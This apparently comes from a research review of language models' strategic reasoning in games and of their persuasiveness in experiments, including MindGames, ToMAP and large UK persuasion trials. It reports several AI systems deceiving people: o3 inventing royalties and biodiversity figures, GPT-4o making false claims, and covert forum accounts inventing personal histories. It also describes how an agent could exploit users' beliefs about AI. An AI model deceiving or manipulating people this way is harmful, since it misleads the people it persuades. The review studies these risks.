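Much of this gap may come from the scoring, which counted a move as correct only if it was the best response to an opponent that never makes mistakes. In the Nash demand game, a level-1 opponent should demand 19, but under the formula above it does so only 41% of the time and usually demands less. Against this opponent, the "correct" demand of 18 earns about 5.9 points on average, while a demand of 15 earns about 10.5. In the auction, the best bid against a level-1 opponent is 3, one more than the bid counted as correct.

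The models' errors fit this explanation. In the auction, their wrong answers were usually within one level of the "correct" one, while in the Nash demand game they were almost always further away. Accuracy stayed high in the modified 11–20 game, where a level-1 opponent makes its intended move about 96% of the time. Some of the models' errors may therefore have been sensible responses to the moves they saw. An agent facing a real person would also do better to allow for her mistakes than to play exactly one level above her.

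Each model was more accurate in trials where it wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. For Sonnet, accuracy was 40.3% in those trials and 19.3% in the rest. Such reasoning may not have caused the higher accuracy, since it may have been more common in easier trials. Sonnet reasoned this way least often, in 6% of trials, yet its overall accuracy with past moves was slightly higher than the other three models'.

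### Fixed levels and simple trends

People often change their level during a game, so an agent must change too to stay one step ahead. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models use a level suited to the type of game and then keep it. This working draft from June 2026 covers only Qwen 2.5, an older family of fairly small models.

The main evidence comes from a ten-round game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a selfish player does best to keep everything. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens per round, while the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly on average. Even the largest model usually still contributed in a known final round.

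Steady contributions are only indirect evidence of a fixed level of reasoning, because they could also come from training that makes models cooperative. Teo found that models trained to follow instructions started with higher contributions than models without that training. Teo's beauty contest had only one round, so it couldn't test whether a model changes its level. The largest model almost always guessed 44.4, which is two steps down from 100 rather than from the usual starting point of 50.

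In the repeated beauty contest run by Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi, the larger Qwen 2.5 models lowered their guesses from round to round. They could still have been reasoning at a fixed level, because a player who always goes one step below the last average will also keep guessing lower. The smallest model sometimes predicted the next average by repeating the last one. In the fourth round, this brought its prediction closer to the true average than the largest model's.

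Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?*, tested in September 2026 whether models rely on shortcuts like this. In their game, 50 agents see a price p and decide whether to join a project. An agent that joins receives θ + βN − p, where θ is its private value for the project and N is the number who join. The larger β is, the more the agent's payoff depends on what the others do. In equilibrium, agents join if their value is at least θ*, which satisfies

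θ* + β·[1 + 49·(1 − F(θ*))] = p

where 1 − F(θ*) is the probability that another agent's value is at least θ*. With β = 0.25, values spread evenly from 0 to 49 and a price of 35, the threshold is 30 and about 19 agents join. Earlier prices don't appear in the formula, so an agent that reasons its way to the equilibrium should do equally well whether prices rise steadily or jump around.

When β was 0.25 and prices rose steadily, showing GPT-5 up to three earlier rounds cut the typical gap between actual and equilibrium participation from 6.2 agents to 0.8. When β was 0.75 and prices followed one sequence of jumps, the gap fell only from 18.7 to 14.2. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model mainly extends trends and does little recursive reasoning.

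Their other results make this conclusion less certain. In a different jumping sequence with β = 0.25, history cut the gap from 17.2 to 3.3. The gaps also varied from 6.2 to 17.2 between sequences when the agents saw no history, so something other than the order of prices seems to have differed. Equilibrium play is the best choice only if the other agents follow it, which these agents didn't, so using past rounds to learn how others behave can be good calibration.

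### Giving people too much credit

In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, play 16 versions of the beauty contest, with 50 answers for each version. The researchers described the models' opponents to match the participants in earlier experiments. The models guessed closer to zero than those participants had. The researchers conclude that the models expect more sophistication from their competitors than human players do.

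Teo reports guesses of around 18 for the models and 37 for people. A guess of 18 is about two and a half steps down from 50. In Nagel's sessions with the same rules, the best guess was about 25, so a guess of 18 would have missed by about 7 and a strict level-2 player's guess of 22 by about 3.

Overestimating how deeply people reason can hurt a player more in other games. In Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, expecting two more steps of reasoning than the students took would have cut a player's average earnings from 23 shekels to about 16. Senders in disclosure games similarly lose out when they reveal bad news to trusting receivers. A model that overestimates a person's reasoning can reason more deeply than she does and still exploit her less well than a shallower agent that predicts her more accurately.

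The guesses alone don't prove that the models misjudged people, because a model that has memorized the textbook answer of zero might also guess low. All five models also failed to identify that a guess of zero can't lose when there are only two players, because the target is then always closer to the lower number.

Other studies found shallower reasoning. *Game-theory behaviour of large language models* (2025) places its agents between levels 0 and 1 in the beauty contest, below people. Both models that Barak and Costa-Gomes tested guessed 50. The size and even the direction of the error vary between models and prompts, so no single correction would fix it.

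Too little sophistication can be just as harmful. In *Not Yet* (Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026), more than 200 people and several language models submitted plans for a game in which two candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. Whoever makes more trips to a state wins it. People took all of the top ten places, even when there were as many plans from models as from people. The models' plans were simpler and more stereotyped.

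Many of the best human plans assigned 21 trips to each of several states, just enough to beat a rival who sends 20 to each of five. Deeper reasoning helped only when its depth suited the opponents. Plans based on more or less reasoning than that had no clear advantage over the most basic ones.

Developers may be able to use data to correct how a model represents people, as Manning and Horton did by fitting a mixture of reasoning depths to the way people had played earlier.

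## A persuasion game that separates mental-state modeling from rhetoric

In the games above, a language model had to judge its opponent from a description or a record of past moves. In a conversation, it can also ask questions. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced a persuasion game called MindGames, in which a persuader who doesn't ask questions will usually lose. The game tests planning theory of mind, the ability to find out what someone knows and wants in order to change it. Rhetoric has no effect on the simple program that was the game's original target, but it may work on people. Comparing the two kinds of target helps show how much persuasion depends on this planning.

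### Two facts out of nine

A persuader and a target exchange messages about three proposals, such as policies on language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, in this example the models' safety, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, but the target knows only five.

The persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The target starts out preferring C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It prefers A only if it learns two particular facts and doesn't learn too much about B.

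In a worked example from the 2026 follow-up by Moore and colleagues, the target likes safety, speed and trust. If a proposal gains a point for each of these it raises and loses a point for each it lowers, C must start exactly one point ahead of both A and B to fit the preferences in the example. The table starts A at zero and adds the missing facts from top to bottom.

| What the target learns | A | B | C | Target's choice |
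|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A raises development speed | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (in a tie, the program keeps its earlier choice) |
| C lowers safety | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B raises speed and trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The persuader wins by stopping after the second fact. Praising A is not enough, and she loses if she tells the target everything. As in the disclosure games, she benefits from withholding facts, but here which facts she should withhold depends on the target.

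In one condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, so she can win with a single message. In the other, she can't see this information and has to ask for it.

Guessing rarely works. The persuader needs two of the nine facts, two others ruin her attempt, and five make no difference. If she states n facts at random, possibly repeating some, her chance of winning is

(7/9)^n · [1 − 2·(6/7)^n + (5/7)^n]

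The first factor is the chance that she avoids both harmful facts, and the second is the chance that her statements then include both facts she needs. Their product is highest, at 7.5%, when she makes six statements.

### A target that ignores rhetoric

In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues ran three experiments with this game. In the first, the target was a program that answers questions truthfully but volunteers nothing. It treats every fact the persuader discloses as true and ignores all other arguments. The language model GPT-4o sorted the persuader's messages into disclosures and questions so the program could respond.

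OpenAI's reasoning model o3 played about 200 games in each condition. The researchers compared it with 124 people from the 2025 study, who had played about as many games. The table shows how often the persuader won in each of the three experiments.

| Target | o3, hidden | People, hidden | o3, shown | People, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
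| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

Against the program, o3 won most games when it could see what the target knew and valued. When it couldn't, it did no better than a persuader disclosing facts at random. It was good at calculating which facts would change the target's choice but bad at collecting the information it needed to do so. People did no better when they could see this information than when they couldn't, so the calculation seems to have been hard for them.

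In the hidden condition, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts per game, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts. Asking first matters because a persuader can't take back a fact once she has disclosed it. In one published game, o3 opened by praising A for raising development speed and public trust, and learned that the target disliked both only after its fourth message.

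OpenAI's earlier model o1-preview showed a similar pattern in the 2025 study. It won 78% of games when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but trailed people by 11 percentage points when it couldn't. About 40% of the time, people asked about everything the target knew and valued, while none of the language models did so more than 23% of the time.

The 2026 paper lists several possible reasons for o3's failure, including limited planning or memory, the program's unnatural silence, and GPT-4o's errors in sorting messages. In a check of 74 messages, GPT-4o missed 8 of the 34 that contained a disclosure. People faced the same program and the same sorting, so the silence and the sorting errors explain the gap only if they affected o3 more. The silence may have done so, because a model trained mostly on cooperative conversation may depend more on a partner who volunteers information.

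### People in assigned roles

In the second experiment, people replaced the program as targets. Each target received a set of values, such as liking safety and disliking fast development, and earned a dollar for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. When persuaders could not see the target's knowledge and values, o3 won 51% of games and human persuaders won 34%. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.103), so o3 no longer trailed people but was not clearly better. When persuaders could see this information, o3 was clearly better (p = 0.005).

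These rates come from 184 of the 413 games, with 35 to 62 in each group. Players left 47 games unfinished, and the researchers excluded another 182 because the target's first choice, made before any messages, didn't fit the assigned values. This exclusion was reasonable, since a target who has misunderstood her role can't show whether persuasion changed her choice. When the researchers put the 182 games back in, o3's advantage in the shown condition remained significant, but its advantage in the hidden condition still wasn't significant after a correction for multiple tests.

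To find out why o3 did so much better against people, Moore and colleagues calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation. In the hidden condition, both o3 and the human persuaders would have won only 2% of their games. So most of the persuaders who succeeded had not disclosed the combination of facts that would have convinced the program.

Part of this gap arises because the program keeps its earlier choice in a tie, whereas a person may go along with the persuader. In the worked example, a person might switch to A as soon as she hears that it raises development speed.

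Such a switch doesn't have to hurt the target. In the example, A is better for her than C, though B would be better still. Across both conditions, 61% of targets' final choices matched the program's, and another 20% looked equally good on the facts disclosed. The remaining 19% were better than the program's choice given all the facts. But targets seem to have rarely found the best proposal, since their bonuses averaged only nine cents.

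With people, o3's weakness also mattered less because they often volunteered what they knew or cared about. In the hidden condition, o3 asked only 0.4 questions per game, far fewer than it had asked the program, and still won half the time.

### People's own views

In the third experiment, targets judged the proposals by their own values. Before the game, they answered survey questions, such as whether they would prefer faster development of language models. In the shown condition, persuaders could see some of these answers. A persuader could now also win by changing what the target cared about.

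With the target's views hidden, o3 won 43% of games and people won 37%, again with no significant difference. With the survey answers visible, o3 won 94% of games (17 of only 18) and people won 54%.

The researchers kept 146 of the 422 games. They again excluded targets whose first choice didn't fit their values, but this time the survey might have been wrong about those values. The rule removed about three-quarters of o3's completed games. With those games included, o3 beat human persuaders significantly in both conditions, but seeing the survey answers no longer gave it a significant advantage (p = 0.127).

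This experiment measured which made-up proposal targets chose at the end of a chat. It doesn't show whether they changed their minds about the underlying issue, or for how long.

The published conversations also show o3 inventing evidence. In a scenario about ocean energy, the game specifies only whether each proposal raises or lowers energy production, marine health and coastal incomes. o3 told one target that the proposal it was arguing for would pay local towns a 2% royalty and increase biodiversity by more than 20%. The target chose that proposal. Inventing evidence is deception, and so a form of manipulation. It requires almost no model of the partner beyond the expectation that they will believe the claim.

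### Whether o3 ignored its targets' minds

Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning theory of mind. They suggest it has learned which kinds of message tend to work, without representing how a person's beliefs and desires cause their choices. They acknowledge that behavior alone can't prove this.

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that people often accept a proposal without hearing the facts that would have convinced the program. They don't show that o3 ignored what people thought, because the calculation of the program's choices counts only the nine facts and misses arguments that suit the person in other ways. In the ocean-energy conversation, for example, the target wrote that the health of the oceans mattered most to her, and o3 replied with claims about reefs, kelp and biodiversity. Such a reply requires at least a shallow partner model,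 although in this game o3 could also see the survey answers.

o3's advantage probably doesn't come only from flooding the conversation with information, which is another of the researchers' explanations. o3 disclosed more facts than people did in all three experiments, and its messages were almost three times as long as theirs in the hidden condition of the second. But after the researchers controlled for persuader and condition, longer messages were associated with less success in that experiment (p = 0.012). The number of different facts disclosed made no clear difference.

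Comparing the hidden and shown conditions comes closer to testing whether knowledge of the target helps. Across the two experiments with people, o3 won 32 of 66 games without this knowledge and 40 of 53 with it, which suggests it used what it knew about its targets. The evidence is fragile, though, because the difference was not significant in the second experiment and depended on the exclusions in the third.

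The targets may also have been easier to persuade than people usually are. They were told to listen to the other player to help them choose, and they weren't warned that this player might be hiding relevant facts. Moore and colleagues expect human persuaders to do better than o3 with targets who examine arguments carefully, but they haven't tested this.

### Newer models change beliefs through actions

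o3 dates from April 2025. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested some newer models on a related task in which players change beliefs through actions instead of arguments. The player moves characters and objects between rooms until each character has the required beliefs. To make Liam wrongly believe that Ava is in the break room, for example, the player can let him see her there, send him out and then move her. Harder tasks require beliefs about other characters' beliefs, or combine up to three goals.

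GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks. It was the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who had each passed two simple versions of the task. On tasks involving false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 48% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 36% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Both people and models did better at producing true beliefs, since a false belief requires the player to control what a character doesn't see.

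These results show that a language model can plan several steps to change what others believe. But the task tests only part of planning theory of mind. The characters obey every instruction, and the player can work out their beliefs from what it has let them see, without asking them anything. This makes the task closer to the shown condition of MindGames, in which o3 already did well. GPT-5's success doesn't show whether a newer model would question a silent target before disclosing facts.

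Slater and colleagues also turned each task into a set of questions about the same beliefs. GPT-5 acted successfully in 82% of the false-belief tasks whose questions it answered correctly and 73% of those whose questions it got wrong, so its answers poorly predicted which tasks it could complete. Sonnet 4.5's answers were somewhat better predictors, with success rates of 52% and 31%.

### Deeper persuaders and skeptical listeners

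Unlike these experiments, a small pilot in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set how deeply the persuader modeled its partner. Language models played both persuader and persuadee. The method builds on Bayesian persuasion, a theory of how a sender can influence a receiver by committing in advance to a rule about what to say.

Suppose an adviser wants a company to hire as many of his students as possible. One-third of the students are excellent and two-thirds are weak. The company gains 1 by hiring an excellent student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one. If the adviser recommends everybody, his recommendation carries no information and the company hires nobody. If he recommends only the excellent students, the company hires one-third of the students. He does best by recommending all the excellent students and just under half of the weak ones. A recommended student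 is then slightly more likely to be excellent than weak, so the company hires everyone he recommends, which is almost two-thirds of the students.

This works only if the company believes the adviser follows his rule. Ordinary conversation doesn't guarantee this belief, so He et al. had their persuader admit that it might mislead the persuadee if the truth were unfavorable. A persuadee who reasons one step further may wonder why the persuader is admitting this.

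The pilot used DeepSeek-V4-pro in 30 scenarios and varied the order of theory of mind for both the persuader and the persuadee. The persuader's success rate fell from 97% to 33% when the persuadee became a second-order skeptic. It rose to 57% when the persuader also used second-order reasoning and addressed the skepticism. Second-order reasoning did not lower the persuader's success rate against a first-order persuadee.

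As in the negotiation experiments, second-order modeling seemed to help when the partner was sophisticated enough to warrant it. However, the recovery was 17 wins instead of 10, which could be due to chance. The second-order persuader also answered the skeptic's objection directly, and this better argument could have helped regardless of how the persuader arrived at it.

Another of their tests examined whether calculations were persuasive for their content or their appearance. A persuadee that knew the theory accepted 80% of the time when the persuader's calculations were correct, 75% when they were irrelevant to the decision, and 56% when they were wrong. Much of the effect apparently came from the appearance of calculation. The only human participants were 25 AI researchers, who compared pairs of messages and judged those based on the theory more persuasive in 61% of comparisons with other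 methods. The study did not measure whether the messages changed the researchers' own views.

### Training a persuader to model its partner

*ToMAP* (Han, Liu and You, 2025) trained small language models to persuade using a model of their partner. The persuader first lists three objections its partner might have. A separate predictor then uses the conversation to estimate how strongly the partner agrees with each one. During training, the persuader earns a reward when its message raises the partner's agreement with the claim.

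All the persuadees were language models instructed to start out opposed to the claim. The table shows how much their agreement rose on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three persuadees and three collections of topics.

| Persuader | Before training | Trained without a partner model | Trained with a partner model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.8 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 21.8 | 24.4 |

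The partner model added just under three points for each persuader, while ordinary training had added more than nine for Llama. Without training, the information helped little. Qwen did slightly worse with it, and GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points.

ToMAP's partner model helped because it estimated which objections the persuadee actually held. Against the persuadee used in training, the Qwen persuader raised agreement by 14.7 points without a partner model, and by only 11.9 when it listed possible objections without estimating how much the persuadee agreed with them. Adding those estimates brought the gain to 19.2 points, close to the 19.4 it achieved when given the persuadee's actual views. ToMAP therefore became more persuasive with a partner model only one step deep, which estimates what the persuadee thinks but not what the persuadee thinks about the persuader.

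Han and colleagues tested their persuaders only on language models. Human experts read 100 conversations and judged the persuadee's final attitude, and their judgments matched the attitude it reported 78% of the time. The advantage of partner modeling didn't always carry over even to other language models. When Llama 3.1 was the persuadee, the Qwen persuader raised agreement by 11.3 points when it used its partner model and by 12.9 when it didn't. A persuader trained on one kind of partner can misjudge another, and people probably differ more from the persuadee used in training than Llama does.

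## Large persuasion trials: what made AI systems effective

ToMAP's persuaders only had to convince other language models. The largest trials of AI persuasion involved thousands of people, and researchers varied what the AI system knew about each person, how it argued, how developers trained it and how fast it could write. None of these trials measured modeling depth, but they show how persuasive a system can be when it knows little about its partner.

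### AI systems against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as targets. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was human or AI. They instructed the AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade with facts and evidence. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

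All the human persuaders except the laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion contest. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the proposals for the experiment and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

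| Persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points. Among those who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

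Coaching did not make the debaters as persuasive as the AI systems. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could practice against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Their effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and remained 4.1 points below that of the AI systems in that experiment.

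Most of the change in opinion wore off. When 2,782 people rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

### Speed and volume

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The AI systems replied with 294 words in under a second. To find out how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to 92 seconds per reply and limited them to about 55 words. These restricted systems were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and did no better than the coached debaters.

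The restriction also cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and a persuader's share of false claims had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

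This is good evidence that the AI systems' advantage depended on how much they could write, but weaker evidence that it came from the claims they made. Slowing the systems changed both speed and length, so the experiment can't separate their effects. People also felt less understood by the slowed systems and enjoyed the conversations less, although their ratings of the arguments and how much they had learned fell further. Long, rapid messages may also have given people less opportunity to think of objections.

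The coached debaters' results suggest that something besides the number of claims matters. Coaching led them to make 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of about 4.6. They were as persuasive as the slowed AI systems while making fewer than half as many claims. Perhaps they picked claims that suited the person, but the experiment didn't measure that. One result counts against this explanation. Human persuaders were no more persuasive when they said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or attentive listening than when they relied on facts.

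Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may look like a strong case. A longer list is also more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If that is what matters, making many claims substitutes for a partner model, because a persuader who makes 37 claims doesn't need to know in advance which one will work. An unconvincing claim seems to have done little harm in these political conversations, but the same approach would fail in MindGames, where some facts ruin the attempt.

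### What knowing the person adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier set of trials that compared personalization with other ways of making AI systems more persuasive. In these trials, 76,977 British adults talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. The table combines the gains with the starting points given in the paper's journal version.

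| What the researchers changed | Effect without it | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the system personal information | 8.5 points | 0.4 points | 5% |
| Told it to use facts and evidence | 8.3 points | 2.3 points | 27% |
| Selected its most persuasive replies, open-source models | 7.3 points | 2.3 points | 32% |
| Selected its most persuasive replies, commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.6 points | 6% |
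| Used ten times as much computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 points | 1.6 points | 15% |

Developers' own training choices could matter even more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers personalized the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the person's initial rating and her written reasons for it. The other two also used facts such as her age and party, either to train the model or to select its replies. None of these methods added more than one point.

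Of the eight strategies tested, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences, both rely heavily on understanding the person. Both did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. That doesn't prove that understanding the person is useless, because the models may have used these techniques badly or had less room for facts.

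Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. At that rate, the slowed AI systems in the later experiment should have lost about 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims. They lost 4.2, which suggests that extra claims had diminishing returns. Accuracy also fell as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of this approach and not the reason it worked, since telling another model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

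The method for selecting replies is a kind of partner model. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a program that predicts how much a possible reply will change the person's belief, given the conversation so far. The system then generated at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to change the belief most. Like the predictor that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on people's choices, this program forecasts how people respond without representing what they think about the system. Forecasting responses helped much more than knowing the person's background for open-source models, while the two gains were similar for commercial models.

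Even a system without a profile could read what the person wrote during the chat, so the gain of 0.4 points measures only what personal information adds to a conversation. The full effect of adapting to the person may be larger. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. Some of this advantage may come from responding to the person's objections, but conversations also leave more time for facts.

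### Conflicting results on personalization

Other studies disagree about personalization, partly because they use the word to mean different things. Argyle et al. (2025) found that messages tailored to a person's traits and beliefs were hardly more persuasive than a single generic message. By contrast, Ticong (2025), in *‘Fascinating and Terrifying’*, describes a study with 900 participants in which GPT-4 beat human debaters more convincingly when it tailored its arguments to its opponent. But comparing GPT-4 with human debaters doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information, because the model may also have been better in other ways.

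Tailoring can also backfire. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people whether an invented city should follow its experts' advice on the budget for a flood barrier. An AI assistant then argued against the experts, using the same arguments for everyone. In some conversations, it explained them in terms of the person's job, studies or hobbies. This made it less persuasive, and so did a warm tone with praise and emojis. Combining the two restored some of the lost effect, but the plain version was still the most persuasive. A system can refer to someone's hobby without understanding what would change her mind.

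In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity, then showed them requests for donations to cancer charities, including some tailored to the wrong kind of person. Correct tailoring helped in one experiment, and incorrect tailoring hurt in the other. The harm from incorrect tailoring resembles the pattern in the strategic games, where a wrong assumption about the partner could leave an agent worse off than having no partner model.

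### Donations and petitions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI systems can also persuade people to donate money. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The difference of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, but the ratio of about three to one is not, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

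A related study gives reason to doubt that the volume of information also explains this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 participants, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions and donate money. In the second experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the model to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the worst of eight ways to get signatures (16.2 points). Letting the model choose among all the techniques worked best for getting signatures (23.7 points).

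A version's effect on opinions was only weakly correlated with the number of signatures it gained (0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight in the other). Comparisons of so few versions could miss a moderate relationship, especially since the eight strategies gained similar numbers of signatures. Still, a count of claims is much better evidence for how AI systems change opinions than for how they get people to act. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while most of the additional action came from people who did. A system seeking signatures might therefore gain more from finding out who already supports the cause than from any particular argument.

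### What the trials imply about depth

A profile of a person's age, party and opinions is a shallow partner model. It can help a system predict which argument she will like, but it doesn't cover what she thinks the system wants or how she will interpret its next move. The small effect of such profiles is therefore not evidence that deeper modeling would add little.

The slowed AI systems provide a more useful test. Slowing a model doesn't remove its ability to reason about the person, yet without its speed and volume it was no better than a coached debater. Whatever depth these models had, it was not enough to beat the best human persuaders on its own. (It might have contributed to the result at full speed, where the models had more space to use what they had worked out.)

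*Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), a University of British Columbia interview, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than people, even though the people were better at asking questions about their partner. GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two from a human persuader and offered practical help, such as naming specific vegan brands.

Deeper modeling might matter more where making extra claims has a downside or where people have reason to be suspicious. Negotiation may be an example, since second-order agents benefited from their added depth in the Colored Trails simulations. Deception requires a system to anticipate doubts and avoid contradicting itself. The persuaders in these trials talked to strangers for a few minutes, and their false claims rarely had consequences for them. A person who could check the claims, or who had caught the system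 lying before, would be harder to persuade.

An AI system that talks to someone every day has time to build trust and use it later, as the simulated trustees did, and might benefit from modeling that person's opinion of it. But it also collects a record of how the person responds, and a shallow predictor could learn the same tactics from that record without modeling the person's opinion. Nobody in these trials had a long relationship with the persuader. Since most of the effect of a single conversation faded within months, Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase that effect.

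### People argue less with a machine they consider fixed

The person's model of the AI system can also affect how much it persuades them. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) describes experiments he ran with a colleague in which people discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Their partner was always a language model instructed to change their minds, but some people believed it was another participant. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more.

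Defending an opinion strengthens it because people have to think of reasons for it. With the AI, people used fewer words such as "but" and "however" and gave fewer reasons for their own position. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought its position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't really hold an opinion, so arguing with it seemed pointless.

Three further results support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told people that the AI could change its mind, and when they asked people to try to persuade it. The advantage disappeared when people received a one-way message because, as Tomaino explains, they couldn't argue with a human author either.

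AI can often be persuaded. *To Be or Not to Be Persuaded* (Bozdag, 2026) reports that language models change their stated positions under persuasion, and more so as a conversation goes on. However, MIT Sloan describes a study of business consultants in which a model defended its original answer harder the more they challenged it. The models evidently differ, or respond differently to different kinds of pressure.

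People may also lower their guard because of what they believe about AI. In research by Tormala and Lu, summarized in Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, people were more open to opposing messages when they thought the messages came from AI. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them, though the last belief would be wrong about a system instructed to persuade.

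These beliefs could also have affected the comparison between fast and slow AI systems. Participants were not told who their partner was, but many may have guessed it was an AI from the instant, 300-word replies. The slowed systems seemed 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale. If people argued back more as a result, that would explain part of the drop in persuasion, regardless of the claims the systems made.

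An agent could exploit this effect by predicting what a person believes about the agent and presenting itself accordingly. This takes one more nested step than predicting her opinion on exercise. A company could also exploit the effect without the agent reasoning this way, by testing two descriptions of its chatbot on users and keeping the one that meets less resistance.

### From paid conversations to ordinary life

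Participants in these trials were paid to talk to a persuader, but outside a trial people can ignore one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That saving would hardly transform politics. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) likewise predicts that most people will still follow little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve.

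Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, estimates that AI systems are between a typical person and a typical professional in persuasive ability when persuasion includes building relationships and attracting attention. This estimate is a judgment that gives more weight to the apparent scarcity of real-world effects than to the experiments. Such effects are hard to observe, and successful covert persuasion would be among the hardest to notice.

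Some evidence also suggests that experiments underestimate what AI systems can do. According to Linch, OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views, and the model ranked around the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts ranked around the 98th percentile at changing minds. The two figures measure different things, and the secret accounts had the advantage of inventing personal histories, including one as a rape victim. Most laboratory studies rule this out, but someone using AI to manipulate people would not follow those rules.

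In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants also talked to the AI for longer than they had to, averaging seven exchanges when they needed only two to be paid. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, so a company that runs one doesn't have to attract an audience first.

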